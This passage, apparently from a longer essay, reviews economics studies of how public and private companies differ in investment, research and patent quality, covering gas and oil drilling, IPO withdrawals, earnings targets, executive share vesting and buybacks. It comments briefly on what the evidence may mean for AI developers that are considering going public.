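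Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may list to pay for research they already plan. The lack of a rise in research spending before listing does not rule this out, because a company waiting for money cannot spend it yet.

### Research as the tax authority sees it

The research figures come from the form companies use to claim a federal tax credit, so a company that does research but never claims the credit appears to do none. Small companies are the most likely not to claim it, because they may not know they qualify or may find the rules too hard to learn. That would exaggerate public companies' lead. When the economists kept only companies that had reported research in at least one year, the gap in the share of investment going to research was almost the same, so ignorance of the credit probably isn't the main explanation.

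This check does not help with companies that claim in some years and not in others. A company might start claiming more consistently after an IPO, when it has a bigger finance department, and its research would then appear to jump in the year it listed. On the other hand, the credit covers only research done in the United States, which understates research more for public companies because they are more likely to have laboratories abroad.

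### Gas wells and the price of gas

Tax returns show how much a company invested, but not how good its opportunities were. Opportunities can be measured better in natural gas drilling, because a rise in the price of gas makes more wells worth drilling for public and private companies alike. For any given project, both also have similar costs and use similar technology. Asker and colleagues measured opportunities by sales growth, which depends partly on what a company's own managers have done.

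*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined 74,670 drilling projects in the United States. Private companies' drilling was 60% less responsive to gas prices than public companies'. If a price rise led public companies to drill 10% more, private ones would drill about 4% more. The difference arose when prices were high, while both groups drilled with similar intensity when prices were low.

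Public companies could expand when gas prices were high because investors gave them the money. The average public company raised outside capital equal to 15% of its assets in high-price years and 6% in low-price years.

Gilje and Taillard then looked at discoveries of gas in shale, a dense rock that needs much more expensive wells. A discovery is close to a natural experiment, since it changes the prospects of every company with drilling rights nearby. Across 102 counties, public companies increased their drilling by 80.5% after discoveries, while private companies on average did not increase theirs. Private companies did adjust their drilling of cheaper conventional wells, so inattention alone doesn't explain the difference.

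### Why private companies sold their shale

After a discovery, private companies sold their shale tracts to public companies 63% of the time and to other private companies 5% of the time. For conventional gas, private companies were as likely as public ones to be the buyers. So private companies were willing to expand, but not into projects that needed a lot of capital.

A difference in the cost of capital is enough to explain these sales. Suppose a tract needs $10 million of drilling this year and will bring in $11.5 million next year. A public company that can raise money at 10% values that payback at about $10.45 million today, so drilling is worth $0.45 million to it. A private company that pays 18% values the payback at $9.75 million and would lose by drilling. If the public company buys the tract for $0.3 million and drills it, both are better off, and the private company gets part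 of the project's value without raising $10 million.

Twelve private gas companies went public instead. There were no IPOs in the first four years of the study, before the shale discoveries, and eleven of the twelve companies said they were listing to get better access to capital for shale drilling. Many others stayed private, because listing has large fixed costs that only companies with the best shale prospects could expect to recover, and because some owners do not want to give up control. The gas companies that listed did so because they already had something to spend the money on, which also shows why it is hard to interpret the rise in research in the tax data.

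Gilje and Taillard reject empire-building as an explanation for the extra drilling. Public companies drilled more than private ones only when prices were high and wells were most profitable, and their share prices rose when they bought gas assets from private companies. The timing evidence is fairly convincing, but the share-price evidence is weaker because investors caught up in a boom may approve of purchases that later turn out badly.

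### The reversal in oil drilling

Public companies' greater responsiveness did not last, at least in oil. Song (2025), in *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry*, studied about 356,000 American wells drilled between 2010 and 2023. Public and private companies responded similarly to oil prices until prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015. From 2016 onward, a $1 rise in the oil price went with a 2.9% increase in drilling by private companies but only a 1.5% increase by public ones. As in the gas study, the gap was concentrated in periods of high prices, but in oil the public companies responded less.

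Lack of money does not explain it, since public companies responded less even than private companies backed by buyout funds, which should have little trouble raising capital. Differences in size and drilling efficiency do not explain it either. Investors' attitudes had changed. Song used a language model to classify the views in 15,000 analysts' reports and found that analysts had become less favorable to higher capital spending and more likely to praise cuts. In a 2022 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a majority of oil and gas executives said shareholder pressure was the main reason public companies were reluctant to invest.

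This may not be short-termism, although it looks like the pressure that critics of the stock market describe. Investors had reason to be wary, since a dollar invested in oil and gas producers at the start of 2010 had grown to only $1.19 by the end of 2019, while a dollar in the S&P 500 index of large American companies had grown to $3.01. Song proposes another explanation, that large public companies hold back because more drilling would push up the price of rigs and crews. If so, restraint raises their profits in both the short and long run, at the expense of oil buyers. No one has measured what the wells they didn't drill would have earned.

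The low returns also cast some doubt on Gilje and Taillard's dismissal of overinvestment. Public companies' easy access to capital helped to finance an expansion that flooded the market. The collapse in prices is a reason not to treat every extra well as a good investment, although it does not prove that the drilling was foolish when companies decided on it. Their study also covers a period when investors were eager to fund growth. In Aghion and Stein's model, managers change course when investors start to care about profit margins instead, and managers in the oil industry seem to have done so.

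### Chemical plants and bad timing

Responding quickly to high prices can even be a mistake if a project takes years. Sheen (2019), in *Do Public and Private Firms Behave Differently?*, studied decisions to expand American production of seven commodity chemicals between 1989 and 2006. Private producers were more likely than public ones to add capacity before demand rose, and less likely to add it before demand fell.

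Chemicals suit this comparison because every producer of a given chemical sells an identical product and faces the same booms and slumps. Some private producers, such as Koch Industries and Cargill, are also as large as their public competitors. Sheen could not see private companies' accounts, but could trace their new plants and expansions through publicity.

According to the University of Oregon's *Research highlights how public and private companies differ*, public companies tended to invest at or near the top of the market. They can raise money most cheaply during a boom, and by the time a new plant opens the boom may be over. Sheen suggests that public companies' managers may also overestimate how long recent growth in demand will last, or may be less careful because they own less of the company. Private companies have a smaller but steadier supply of capital. Some sold plants to public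 companies shortly before a downturn.

That last finding suggests that private owners may also have sold their shale partly because public buyers were overpaying. Gilje and Taillard's evidence on capital-heavy wells still favors the cost of capital as the main reason, since public buyers' eagerness to overpay would not by itself explain why private companies kept buying conventional gas.

Sheen found that the public producers spent at the wrong time, which does not fit the usual account of short-termism, in which managers spend too little. Measuring only how much companies invest, or how strongly they react to current prices, could make this poor timing look like an advantage.

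### How cheap capital can hide short-termism

Access to capital and pressure for quick results can both affect the same company. Suppose a private company pays 15% for capital, so it turns down any project that returns less. After listing, it can raise money at 10%, but its managers worry about the share price and approve only projects that return at least 13%. The company now invests more, because it takes on projects that return between 13% and 15%. It is also short-termist, because it rejects projects that return between 10% and 13%, which are worth more than they cost. A comparison of investment before and after the listing would show only the increase.

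The March 2018 draft by Feldman and colleagues makes a related point with a simple model of which companies choose to list:

value if public = value if private + b − c(h)

Here h is the horizon of the company's projects, meaning how long they take to pay off. The cost of short-termism, c(h), rises with h. The total benefit of being public, including cheaper capital, is b. The company lists if b is greater than c(h).

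For a drug developer, b might be $100 million and c(h) $40 million, while for a restaurant chain they might be $5 million and $10 million. The drug developer would list and the restaurant chain would stay private. The public company would then invest far more in long-term research than the private one, even though listing had cost it $40 million in abandoned or distorted projects. If companies with long-term projects also benefit most from public capital, they will tend to be public despite the pressure.

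Feldman and colleagues therefore claim only that short-termism does not outweigh the benefits of being public. Even this claim describes public companies as they are, and it would establish the effect of listing only if the selection problem were solved. The benefit also depends on how hard it was for a company to raise money before listing. A private company that can already raise billions from venture funds gains less from the stock market than a gas driller with no outside investors, so it has less to offset whatever pressure a listing brings.

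### How both sets of findings can be true

Much of the apparent conflict between the tax study and the matched-firm study by Asker and colleagues comes from what each measured. Asker and colleagues had no research figures for private companies, and research is where public companies invest more. A footnote in *The Long and the Short of It* cites their test that added public companies' research spending, but that test covered only how responsive investment was to investment opportunities.

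The findings on physical investment are harder to reconcile. Asker and colleagues found that private companies invest nearly twice as much as public ones, while Feldman and colleagues found little difference. The unusual private companies in Sageworks may explain part of this, and the different denominators may explain more. Asker and colleagues divided investment by total assets, including cash, and their public companies held much more cash than the private ones. Suppose a public and a private company each have total assets of $70 million, but the public one has $35 million of buildings and equipment and the private one has $50 million. If each spends 10% of the value of its buildings and equipment on new equipment, they invest at the same rate by Feldman and colleagues' measure. By Asker and colleagues' measure, the private company invests 7.1% and the public one 5%.

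Selling old assets also lowers investment by Asker and colleagues' measure, but not in the tax returns, which count only property newly put to use. If American public companies sold more old assets than private ones did, as happened in Japan, their investment would look lower relative to private companies in Asker and colleagues' study than in the tax returns.

Asker and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues largely agree on the effect of earnings pressure. Both found signs of it in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. In Feldman and colleagues' study, public companies' lead in research was smaller in those industries but never disappeared. The September draft adds that companies there spent less on long-lived property and research and more on short-lived equipment, as one would expect if managers wanted quick results. The gas results also fit this pattern. According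 to the September draft's account of Gilje and Taillard's work, share prices in oil and gas react relatively little to earnings, so drillers should have felt less pressure than most public companies. Wells are also easy for investors to see, and Stein expected managers to cut visible investments last.

Most companies list to raise money, and in the tax data research rose after the IPO. Research fell after the 90 cash-out IPOs studied by Asker and colleagues, which raised no money for the company itself. The comparison is rough because the samples cover different periods and the owners chose when to sell, but it suggests that the rise in research comes from the money a listing brings in rather than from the listing itself.

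## What happens to innovation after a company goes public

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied American companies, most of them in technology, and found that going public lowered the average quality of their patents by about 40% but did not change the number of patents. He measured quality by how often later inventors cited each patent. These counts give some idea of what kind of research a company is doing, which its budget doesn't show. The budget may grow after an IPO, but a drug company can spend $30 million on a new class of medicine or on a slow-release version of an old one.

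### Companies that filed for an IPO and withdrew

Comparing a company's patents before and after its IPO would run into the selection problem. Bernstein (2011), a longer draft with the same title, shows that companies about to list had patents with 89% more citations than comparable ones. Quality that high would probably decline whether or not the company listed, and it began to decline two years before the IPO.

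Bernstein therefore compared these companies with others that filed for an IPO and then withdrew, as happens to about a fifth of filings. The draft covers filings from 1985 to 2003 and follows each company's patents from three years before the filing to five years after. Among companies with at least one patent in that period, 1,488 listed and 323 withdrew. The two groups were similar in size, age, research spending, profitability and patent quality when they filed, but those that withdrew had more cash relative to their assets.

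But companies also choose whether to withdraw. If the weaker ones tend to withdraw, those that go public will have better patents later for reasons unrelated to the listing.

### How the Nasdaq serves as an instrument

After filing to go public, a company spends a few months marketing its shares to investors. If share prices on the Nasdaq, an exchange with many technology companies, fall during that time, investors offer less and some companies withdraw. Companies can't easily wait for a recovery, because a filing lapses 270 days after its last amendment and they can't sell shares privately in the meantime. In the two months after filing, the Nasdaq rose by an average of 3% for companies that went on to list and fell by an average of 6% for those that withdrew.

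A company's inventiveness doesn't affect whether the Nasdaq falls in those two months. Bernstein could therefore use market movements as an instrument, by comparing companies that filed in the same year but met different markets. The draft illustrates the method with a hypothetical example of three types of company. Strong companies always list, weak ones always withdraw, and middling ones list only if the Nasdaq rises. If they stayed private, their patents would score 2.6, 1.4 and 2.0 respectively for quality, where 1 is the average for patents of the same year and technology. Listing lowers any company's score by 0.8.

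| Type of company | If the Nasdaq rises | If the Nasdaq falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | lists, 1.8 | lists, 1.8 |
| Middling | lists, 1.2 | withdraws, 2.0 |
| Weak | withdraws, 1.4 | withdraws, 1.4 |
| Average | 1.47 | 1.73 |

If all six cases are equally likely, companies that list score 1.6 on average, and so do companies that withdraw. Comparing the two groups shows no effect because the companies that list were stronger to begin with, which offsets the harm from listing. Comparing the columns instead gives the right answer. Average quality is 0.27 lower when the market rises, and the rise leads one company in three to list when it otherwise would not have. Dividing 0.27 by one third gives 0.8, the harm from listing.

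Bernstein's data were similar. A simple comparison showed no difference between companies that listed and companies that withdrew, but the instrumental-variable estimate was a fall of 0.83.

Market movements clearly affect whether companies list. Companies that faced the worst 25% of market movements for their filing year were about 11 percentage points less likely to do so. Showing that market movements don't affect later patents in some other way is harder. Companies that faced sharp falls looked much like others that filed in the same year. News about a whole technology should not distort the results either, because Bernstein compared each patent with others in its own field. If market movements carried news about future inventions, the Nasdaq's movements in the two months after a company's decision might also have predicted the quality of its later patents, but Bernstein found that they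 did not.

That check cannot rule out effects that arise only while a company is selling its shares. A company that lists after the market rises gets a better price than one that lists after it falls, so it has more money and richer employees. Part of the estimated effect could come from this rather than from being listed. Also, a bad market changed the decision of only about one company in nine, so the method multiplies any difference in patent quality by about nine, including any difference that listing did not cause.

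The estimate applies to companies that a market dip can dissuade from going public. Bernstein found a similar effect when he used only extreme market swings, which change more companies' decisions. The estimate is still less informative about companies that would list in almost any market, and Anthropic may be one of them.

### Less novel patents

The draft's main estimate was a 43.5% fall in average patent quality, which its abstract rounded up to about 50%. The published figure is 40%. Listed companies did not file more patents, and the quality of each company's best patent fell by about as much as the average, which suggests that the fall did not come from companies also patenting their minor ideas. The gap appeared only from the second year after companies filed to go public, which makes sense because research takes time. Leaving out companies that filed in 1999 and 2000, during the internet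 bubble, gave similar results.

The companies that listed also drew on fewer technologies. Their patents declined by 48.6% in the fields where they had already been strongest and did not decline significantly in other fields. So the decline does not seem to come from companies expanding into fields they knew little about.

Citations are a reasonable measure of how much other inventors build on an idea, and Bernstein cites research finding that companies with more heavily cited patents are worth more. But he counted citations only in the year the patent office approved a patent and the next three years, so an invention that takes a decade to catch on would look unimportant. If private companies do more of this slow work, the measure understates their lead. Patents also leave out research that a company publishes or keeps secret. AI developers do a lot of both, so we can't assume the 40% figure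 applies to their safety research.

Within five years, 18% of the companies that withdrew had listed at a second attempt, and other companies had bought 29%. Buyers also took over 24% of the companies that listed at the first attempt. Bernstein kept following the patents after these events, tracing individual inventors inside the buyer where necessary. He therefore compares listing now with not listing now, rather than with staying private permanently. If listing does harm novelty, the second attempts will have made his estimate of the harm too small. Takeovers could bias the estimate in either direction, since a buyer might give researchers better laboratories or close their projects.

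### Inventors who left and inventors who stayed

Patents name the inventors and usually their employer, so Bernstein could see who changed employers. Inventors were 18% more likely to leave if their company went public. Among those who stayed, the quality of new patents fell by 48%.

Companies that went public lost their better inventors. Before the filing, the inventors who later left had produced more heavily cited patents than those who stayed. The reverse was true at companies that withdrew their filings. Newly listed companies also hired more inventors from elsewhere, whose patents were better than those of the inventors who stayed but not as good as those of the inventors who had left.

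Bernstein could count someone as leaving only if they later patented something at another company. An engineer who retired on IPO money was not counted, so the number who left may have been larger. The people he did count were still inventing after they left. Newly listed companies were also more likely to produce spin-offs, so some of their ideas probably continued in new companies.

Departures alone cannot explain the decline, because the inventors who stayed also produced worse patents. But losing talented colleagues may have made those inventors less productive.

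### Innovation bought from outside

In the three years before the IPO, 9% of companies made an acquisition. Afterwards, 66% made at least one, compared with 24% of the companies that withdrew their IPOs. In the published article, acquired patents made up almost a third of the newly listed companies' patents over five years and were of higher quality than the patents those companies produced themselves. Most of the acquired companies were private.

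The draft found a significant decline only among companies that had not bought outside technology. This counts against the idea that managers neglected their own laboratories because they could now buy technology, since the decline should then have been worst at the companies that bought the most. The finding doesn't prove that acquisitions protect a company's own research, because the companies chose whether to make them.

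In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein cautions that his results do not show that IPOs are bad for innovation overall. The prospect of an IPO may encourage people to start inventive companies, and an inventor who leaves to found a new company may be more useful there. In-house innovation can therefore suffer without harming the economy as a whole.

### Career concerns and newly rich inventors

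Bernstein favors the explanation that managers worry about their careers. Shareholders with small stakes have little reason to study a complicated project, so a chief executive who fears a takeover or dismissal may choose projects that are easy to explain and unlikely to fail. Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason in 2010 for keeping Facebook private, saying a fluctuating share price would make it harder to take big risks with new products.

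Inventors may also lose motivation. Google warned in its 2004 IPO prospectus that many key employees already fully owned their initial stock options and might not have enough financial reason to stay. Those who stay own a smaller share of the company, so they gain less from a breakthrough.

To separate these explanations, Bernstein looked at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. These chief executives are harder to remove and should feel less market pressure, while the inventors' wealth should not depend on who chairs the board. At these companies, patent quality fell by 20%, which was not statistically significant, and inventors were no more likely to leave. At companies where someone else chaired the board, quality fell by 64% and inventors were 10.8% more likely to leave.

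This supports the career explanation only moderately. The test covers filings from 1996 onward, and Bernstein estimated the two effects separately without testing whether they differed. A chief executive who chairs the board may also be a founder who likes ambitious research and would have protected it anyway. Bernstein had no data on inventors' pay, and he acknowledges that he cannot rule out their incentives as an explanation.

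### A shift towards selling products

Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, argues against another possible explanation, that companies sensibly use the money from listing to sell what they have already invented. Under this explanation, companies that stay private may have to keep inventing because they can't afford to build factories and sales teams. But patent quality also fell at the largest companies, which had the most money, and in software, where bringing a product to market should cost less than in drugs. It even fell at companies that had said they were listing mainly to pay for innovation.

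Larrain, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Commercialization Strategy*, found stronger support for it in Europe. They applied the same kind of instrument to 3,467 attempted IPOs in 16 countries between 1997 and 2017, using market returns over the 30 days before each company listed or withdrew. Listing raised profitability, sales per employee and the number of countries where companies operated. It also reduced patenting, with the steepest fall in exploratory patents, which rely mostly on knowledge new to the company. Patents based on a company's existing knowledge increased slightly.

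Higher profits could still reflect short-termism, because the main analysis covers only the two years after the attempted IPO, and in Stein's model a manager who cancels good projects also raises profits at first. But Larrain and colleagues report that their results hold over a longer period, and expanding into foreign markets is an unlikely way to raise this year's reported profits.

Their study also checks the instrument again. Market returns just after the attempted IPO predicted neither whether a company listed nor its later profits, which matches Bernstein's result. But the share price a company gets could distort this study in the same way as Bernstein's. The estimated gain in profitability is also very large, at close to one standard deviation, or about 24% of assets. They consider an effect of this size plausible, but it may partly reflect the method magnifying small differences.

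*The Effects of Public and Private Equity Markets on Firm Behavior* (2022), Bernstein's review of the research, gives commercialization a larger role than his earlier work did. It concludes that listed companies can focus more on commercialization and profit because their capital is cheaper, but that they are less suited to risky long-term projects. A less novel patent can still be the better investment, so a fall in novelty alone does not establish short-termism.

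### Industries that need outside money

*Financial dependence and innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) found that the effect of listing depends on how much a company needs outside finance. It compared 2,214 American private companies with public ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 1994 to 2004. In industries whose investment exceeds the cash they generate, public companies spent more on research and had better patents. In industries that can pay for their own investment, public companies had no such advantage.

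They also studied companies close to the Nasdaq's minimum requirements for staying listed. Not every company that falls short loses its listing, but the chance of losing it jumps at the limit. In industries that need outside money, companies that lost their listing later did less research and produced fewer patents than those that kept it. There was no such effect in other industries. This comparison handles the selection problem better than the matched comparison does, but it applies to companies in trouble. For them, losing a listing may frighten off lenders and customers, unlike choosing to remain private.

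Acharya and Xu suggest that going public may harm innovative companies that don't need outside money, because it exposes them to impatient investors. However, their main comparison shows only that such companies gain no advantage from going public.

These results conflict less with Bernstein's than they seem. The companies he studied had all been strong enough to attempt an IPO, and venture investors backed about half of those that withdrew, so many of them could probably raise money without listing. The private companies Acharya and Xu studied include many that had never tried to list and may have had fewer ways to pay for research. An AI developer that can raise billions privately is more like the companies Bernstein studied in this respect.

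### New knowledge and existing knowledge

Research at public companies may also be more conventional. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* (Gao, Hsu and Li, 2018) studied American companies from 1997 to 2008, mostly mature ones that neither listed nor delisted in that time. Public companies' patents were less exploratory than private companies' patents. They covered a narrower range of knowledge, relied more on existing knowledge, and were less often in fields new to the company. The difference remained when the researchers matched similar companies and when they used withdrawn IPOs with market returns as an instrument.

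According to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* found that companies introduced more innovations after an IPO than before, but these innovations were more conservative and less groundbreaking.

About 93% of the private companies that Gao and colleagues studied were in the data because they had enough shareholders to have to file accounts with the SEC. Few had much backing from venture or buyout funds, so they are a poor guide to private AI developers. But they do help narrow down why public companies explore less. Like public companies, they had many owners and published accounts, but they had no share price on an exchange. Scattered ownership and disclosure alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the difference.

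Gao and colleagues then divided the public companies by how much short-term pressure their managers were likely to feel. The gap with private companies was wider where chief executives could sell their shares sooner, where a hostile takeover was easier, or where more shareholders were institutions that trade frequently. This is what one would expect if market pressure discourages exploration. However, a board that plans to improve existing products may also let its chief executive sell sooner, and those institutions may prefer companies whose research pays off quickly.

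## Earnings targets and cuts to research spending

Gao and colleagues had to infer how much pressure managers felt from general features of a company, such as how soon its chief executive could sell shares. Other researchers have studied moments when managers have a strong reason to want better results, because the company is about to miss its earnings target or because they will soon be free to sell some of their own shares. An earnings target is the profit that investors expect a company to report, usually the average of analysts' forecasts. Cutting research helps a company reach its target because research spending is deducted directly from that year's profit.

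### What finance executives said they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 401 American companies in late 2003 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They e-mailed 3,174 members of a professional organization, of whom 267 replied, and got another 134 responses at a conference in New York. The overall response rate was 10.4%. They also interviewed 20 executives at length. Their main results cover the 312 companies they could identify as publicly listed.

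In one question, executives were asked which steps their own company might take, within the accounting rules, if it looked like it might miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter.

| Possible step | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Record revenue this quarter instead of next, if either is justified | 40.4% |
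| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Buy back shares | 12.4% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

The first figure could include executives who would trim only the advertising budget, and the question was about what a company might do, so we can't read the figure as the share that would cut research. The second figure is more informative because these executives accepted that the delay would cost the company something.

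Another question described a project that would return 16% to a company whose capital costs 12%, but would take 10 cents off this quarter's earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Analysts expected $1.90. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average if the company was on course for $2.00 and would still reach the target. The chance fell to 59% if the company was on course for exactly $1.90, and to 52% if it was on course for $1.40 and would miss badly either way. Executives therefore seem reluctant to reduce profit in any bad quarter, not only when a target is within reach.

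Over 80% said that meeting targets helps the share price, and 77% that it helps the management team's reputation. Only 40% mentioned employees' bonuses. One of the interviewed executives said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Several explained that investors expect a well-run company to find the last cent or two of earnings it needs to meet its target, so they take a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble. Managers in Stein's model face a similar trap, because investors assume they are raising current earnings at the expense of future ones and mark down any company that stops.

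Executives' survey answers are weaker evidence than their actual behavior. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may not match actions, that executives may repeat what they learned at business school, and that those who replied may be unusual. The survey also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when admitting to a spending cut was probably easier than admitting to adjusting the accounts. On the other hand, executives had little reason to falsely say they would sacrifice value, because saying so doesn't flatter them.

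### Companies just above and just below the forecast

*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compares listed companies that narrowly met analysts' earnings forecasts with those that narrowly missed them. The data run from 1990 to 2018 and cover about 1,500 companies, which together did about half of US research in 2018. The forecast is the analysts' median at the start of the financial year.

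Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast. Selling, general and administrative costs, which include advertising, grew 3.5 points less. Spending on buildings and equipment grew 2 points less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Managers who want to raise this year's profit would cut research and administrative costs rather than buildings, since canceling a building adds little to this year's profit. They can also cut research quickly. In 2008 about 40% of companies' in-house research budgets went on materials, equipment and facilities rather than staff.

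Spending less on research raises any company's reported profit, so some link between the two is inevitable. That link should appear as a gradual slope across all companies, which Terry's method accounts for. A sudden drop in research growth exactly where profit meets the forecast therefore suggests that some managers cut research to meet it.

The average gap may hide much larger cuts at a few companies. Suppose 100 companies would naturally land just below the forecast and 100 just above it, and 28 of the first group cut research to reach the forecast. That leaves 72 below and 128 above, which matches the ratio of about 1.8 to 1 that Terry found for companies within 10% of the forecast. If no other company changed its research, the 4.4-point gap in average research growth means that these 28 each cut theirs by about 20 points. In reality, some companies would reach the forecast by adjusting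 their accounts instead, so the research cuts could be fewer and deeper.

Companies that just met the forecast also had about 23 percentage points less growth in patents over the next four years, so they probably did less research rather than just relabeling it. Their top executives earned 3.6% more than those at companies that just missed, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, against an average departure rate of 12.3%.

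Terry does not present these gaps as the effect of meeting a forecast, because companies choose whether to meet it. A company with a big research budget can find a few million dollars to cut more easily than one with a small budget. If companies with better prospects have bigger budgets, they will be overrepresented among those that just meet the forecast. This would help explain why investors reward companies for meeting forecasts, and why those companies may do well later even if they cut useful research.

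### An estimate of the cost to the economy

Terry then built a model of the whole economy to estimate what earnings targets cost. It assumes that managers like research for its own sake, perhaps for the prestige or because it makes their companies bigger, so they would do too much of it if nobody restrained them. Boards respond by penalizing managers who miss analysts' forecasts. For a manager,

perceived cost of $1 of research = 1 − private benefit + penalty × increase in the chance of missing the target

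Terry chose the model's values to fit listed companies' research, sales, profits and forecast errors. In the fitted model, managers get a private benefit of about 9 cents from each dollar of research, and the pressure to meet earnings targets offsets an average of 2.4 cents of that. Managers therefore treat a dollar of research as if it cost 93 cents on average, compared with 91 cents without the pressure. They still do slightly too much research from the shareholders' point of view, but managers close to their targets sometimes cut research that was worth doing.

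In this model, removing the pressure would lower the average company's value by about 1.25%. But research also helps other innovators and consumers, who don't pay for it, so the economy as a whole would gain. Annual growth would rise by 0.047 percentage points, from 2% to about 2.05%. People would benefit as much as if their consumption rose by 1.1%.

The gain to shareholders comes partly from the model's assumption that boards choose the amount of pressure that maximizes the company's value. Boards can choose to apply none, so in the model, pressure can't make a company worth less. Terry makes this assumption because boards could protect managers from earnings targets and mostly don't. Another explanation, from Stein's model, is that a board can't easily convince investors that its managers have stopped cutting.

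The estimate of lost growth also varies with the assumptions. It falls to 0.023 points if managers know more than outsiders about which projects are good, and rises to 0.060 if Terry uses only companies that spend heavily on research. Terry (2017), an earlier draft with the same title, put the loss at 0.1% a year, about twice the published figure. Another version adds private companies and lowers the estimate to 0.039 points, but it assumes that those companies face no pressure and always choose the right amount of research, so it provides no evidence about the effect of being publicly listed.

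### When a chief executive's shares vest

In Stein's model, managers cut more good projects if they plan to sell more of their shares soon. Actual share sales are a poor test of this, because a chief executive who learns of bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) instead uses the dates on which executives' shares and options vest, when executives become free to sell the shares or use the options. Boards usually set these dates several years ahead, so the dates should have little to do with a company's prospects in a particular quarter.

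The study covers 26,724 company-quarters, using pay data for 2006 to 2010, and compares each company with itself at other times. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more of their shares that quarter, 16% above the average. Growth in research and net capital investment fell by 0.2% of assets a year, which was 11% of the average rate of investment and about $1.8 million a year for the median company. Research alone also fell significantly.

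Edmans and colleagues consider two explanations other than short-termism. The first is that boards might time vesting for quarters when they expect few good projects, but boards would have to predict those quarters years ahead. The result also held when the study counted only shares and options granted at least two years earlier. The second is that chief executives may usually invest too much and stop wasting money when they care about the share price. If so, they might also cut waste elsewhere, but production and operating costs did not fall relative to sales. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because a chief executive could cancel a wasteful project without changing anything else.

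Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance in quarters when more shares vested, and chief executives concentrated their sales just after such announcements. This supports the idea that they wanted a high share price when they sold. But the personal gain looks modest, since sales averaged about $875,000 a quarter and a 2% higher share price would add only $17,500. Many chief executives sell nothing in most quarters and much more in others, so the motive is stronger for some of them.

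None of this shows that the canceled investments were good. A follow-up paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), explains that the economists could not use long-run share returns to find out, because many other decisions affect those returns.

The study includes no private companies, but it suggests that the effect of being publicly listed depends on how a company pays its executives. Private companies may also grant shares that vest over time, but their executives usually can't sell those shares until they find a buyer or the company organizes a sale. Vesting therefore gives them less reason to improve this quarter's results.

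### Buying back shares to reach a target

A company can also raise earnings per share by buying back its own shares. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gives the example of a company with one billion shares that is about to earn $2.99 a share when analysts expect $3.00. It spends $600 million buying back 10 million shares at $60 each. It loses about $5 million in after-tax interest on that cash, so its profit falls from $2.99 billion to just under $2.985 billion. That is $3.01 for each of the remaining 990 million shares, which beats the forecast.

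The economists used data on listed American companies from 1988 to 2010. They calculated what each company would have earned per share without any buyback, then compared companies that would have fallen just short of the forecast with those that would have met it. About 3.5% of the companies just short of the forecast made buybacks big enough to raise earnings per share by at least a cent, compared with less than 1.5% of the others.

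Companies reduced capital spending by about 10% of the average, employment by 5% and research by 3% in the four quarters after buybacks made for this reason. Terry found a clear fall in research but not in capital spending. The two results are compatible because a manager who wants higher profit this year gains most by cutting research, while one who has just spent $600 million on buybacks needs cash, and canceling a factory saves cash just as effectively as canceling research.

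This design handles the selection problem better than Terry's comparison because it sorts companies by their earnings before any buyback. Companies just above and just below their forecasts had behaved similarly beforehand. Among companies that rarely used buybacks to reach targets, for example because they were short of money, falling just below the forecast had little or no connection with later investment. However, a company that met its forecast by cutting research in the same quarter counts as having met it without a buyback, so the comparison group may include companies that cut research to meet their forecasts.

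The buybacks did not harm share prices or later profitability on average, so it is hard to argue that the lost investment was generally valuable. But companies that cut investment in the same quarter had a share-price reaction 0.23% weaker than that of companies that reached the target without such cuts, and they performed worse afterwards. Some of them may have given up good projects, but they may also have been weaker companies with less cash to spare. The economists treat this evidence as only suggestive.

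Only 12.4% of the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed said their companies might use buybacks in this way. Buybacks also require spare cash, so these results apply mainly to established companies and much less to ones that still depend on investors' money to grow.

### Better patents and less productive plants

Two later studies of companies that came under this kind of pressure reached different conclusions. Almeida, Fos and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation under Pressure*, used the same threshold and found that other inventors cited the companies' new patents more often and that the patents were worth more. Most of the improvement came from companies that were already good at turning research into patents and that reorganized their research without cutting it.

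This is the best evidence that pressure can remove waste. If pressure to reach earnings targets improves patents, it is unlikely to explain Bernstein's finding that patent quality falls after companies go public. However, the newly listed companies Bernstein studied may respond differently from established ones with cash for buybacks.

Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, used plant-level census data and found that companies with an incentive to buy back shares to meet earnings targets became less productive, both at individual plants and overall. These companies invested less in technology that raises productivity and allocated resources less efficiently among their plants.

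Both studies could be right if companies improved their research while neglecting their factories. The fall in productivity is hard to explain if managers cut only waste. But an investment can raise productivity and still cost more than it brings in, so the fall doesn't directly show that companies gave up projects worth more than they cost. Neither study supports a general rule that pressure to reach a target damages research.

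### Targets at private companies

The studies of forecasts and buybacks cannot include private companies, because analysts rarely publish earnings forecasts for them. Private companies may still have other targets. The only direct comparison between public and private companies comes from the survey by Graham and colleagues, which included 46 private companies.

| Answer | Listed | Private |
|---|---|---|
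| Might cut discretionary spending to reach a target | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| Might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Meets targets to support the share price | 82.2% | 39.1% |
| Meets targets to get or keep a credit rating | 39.5% | 69.6% |
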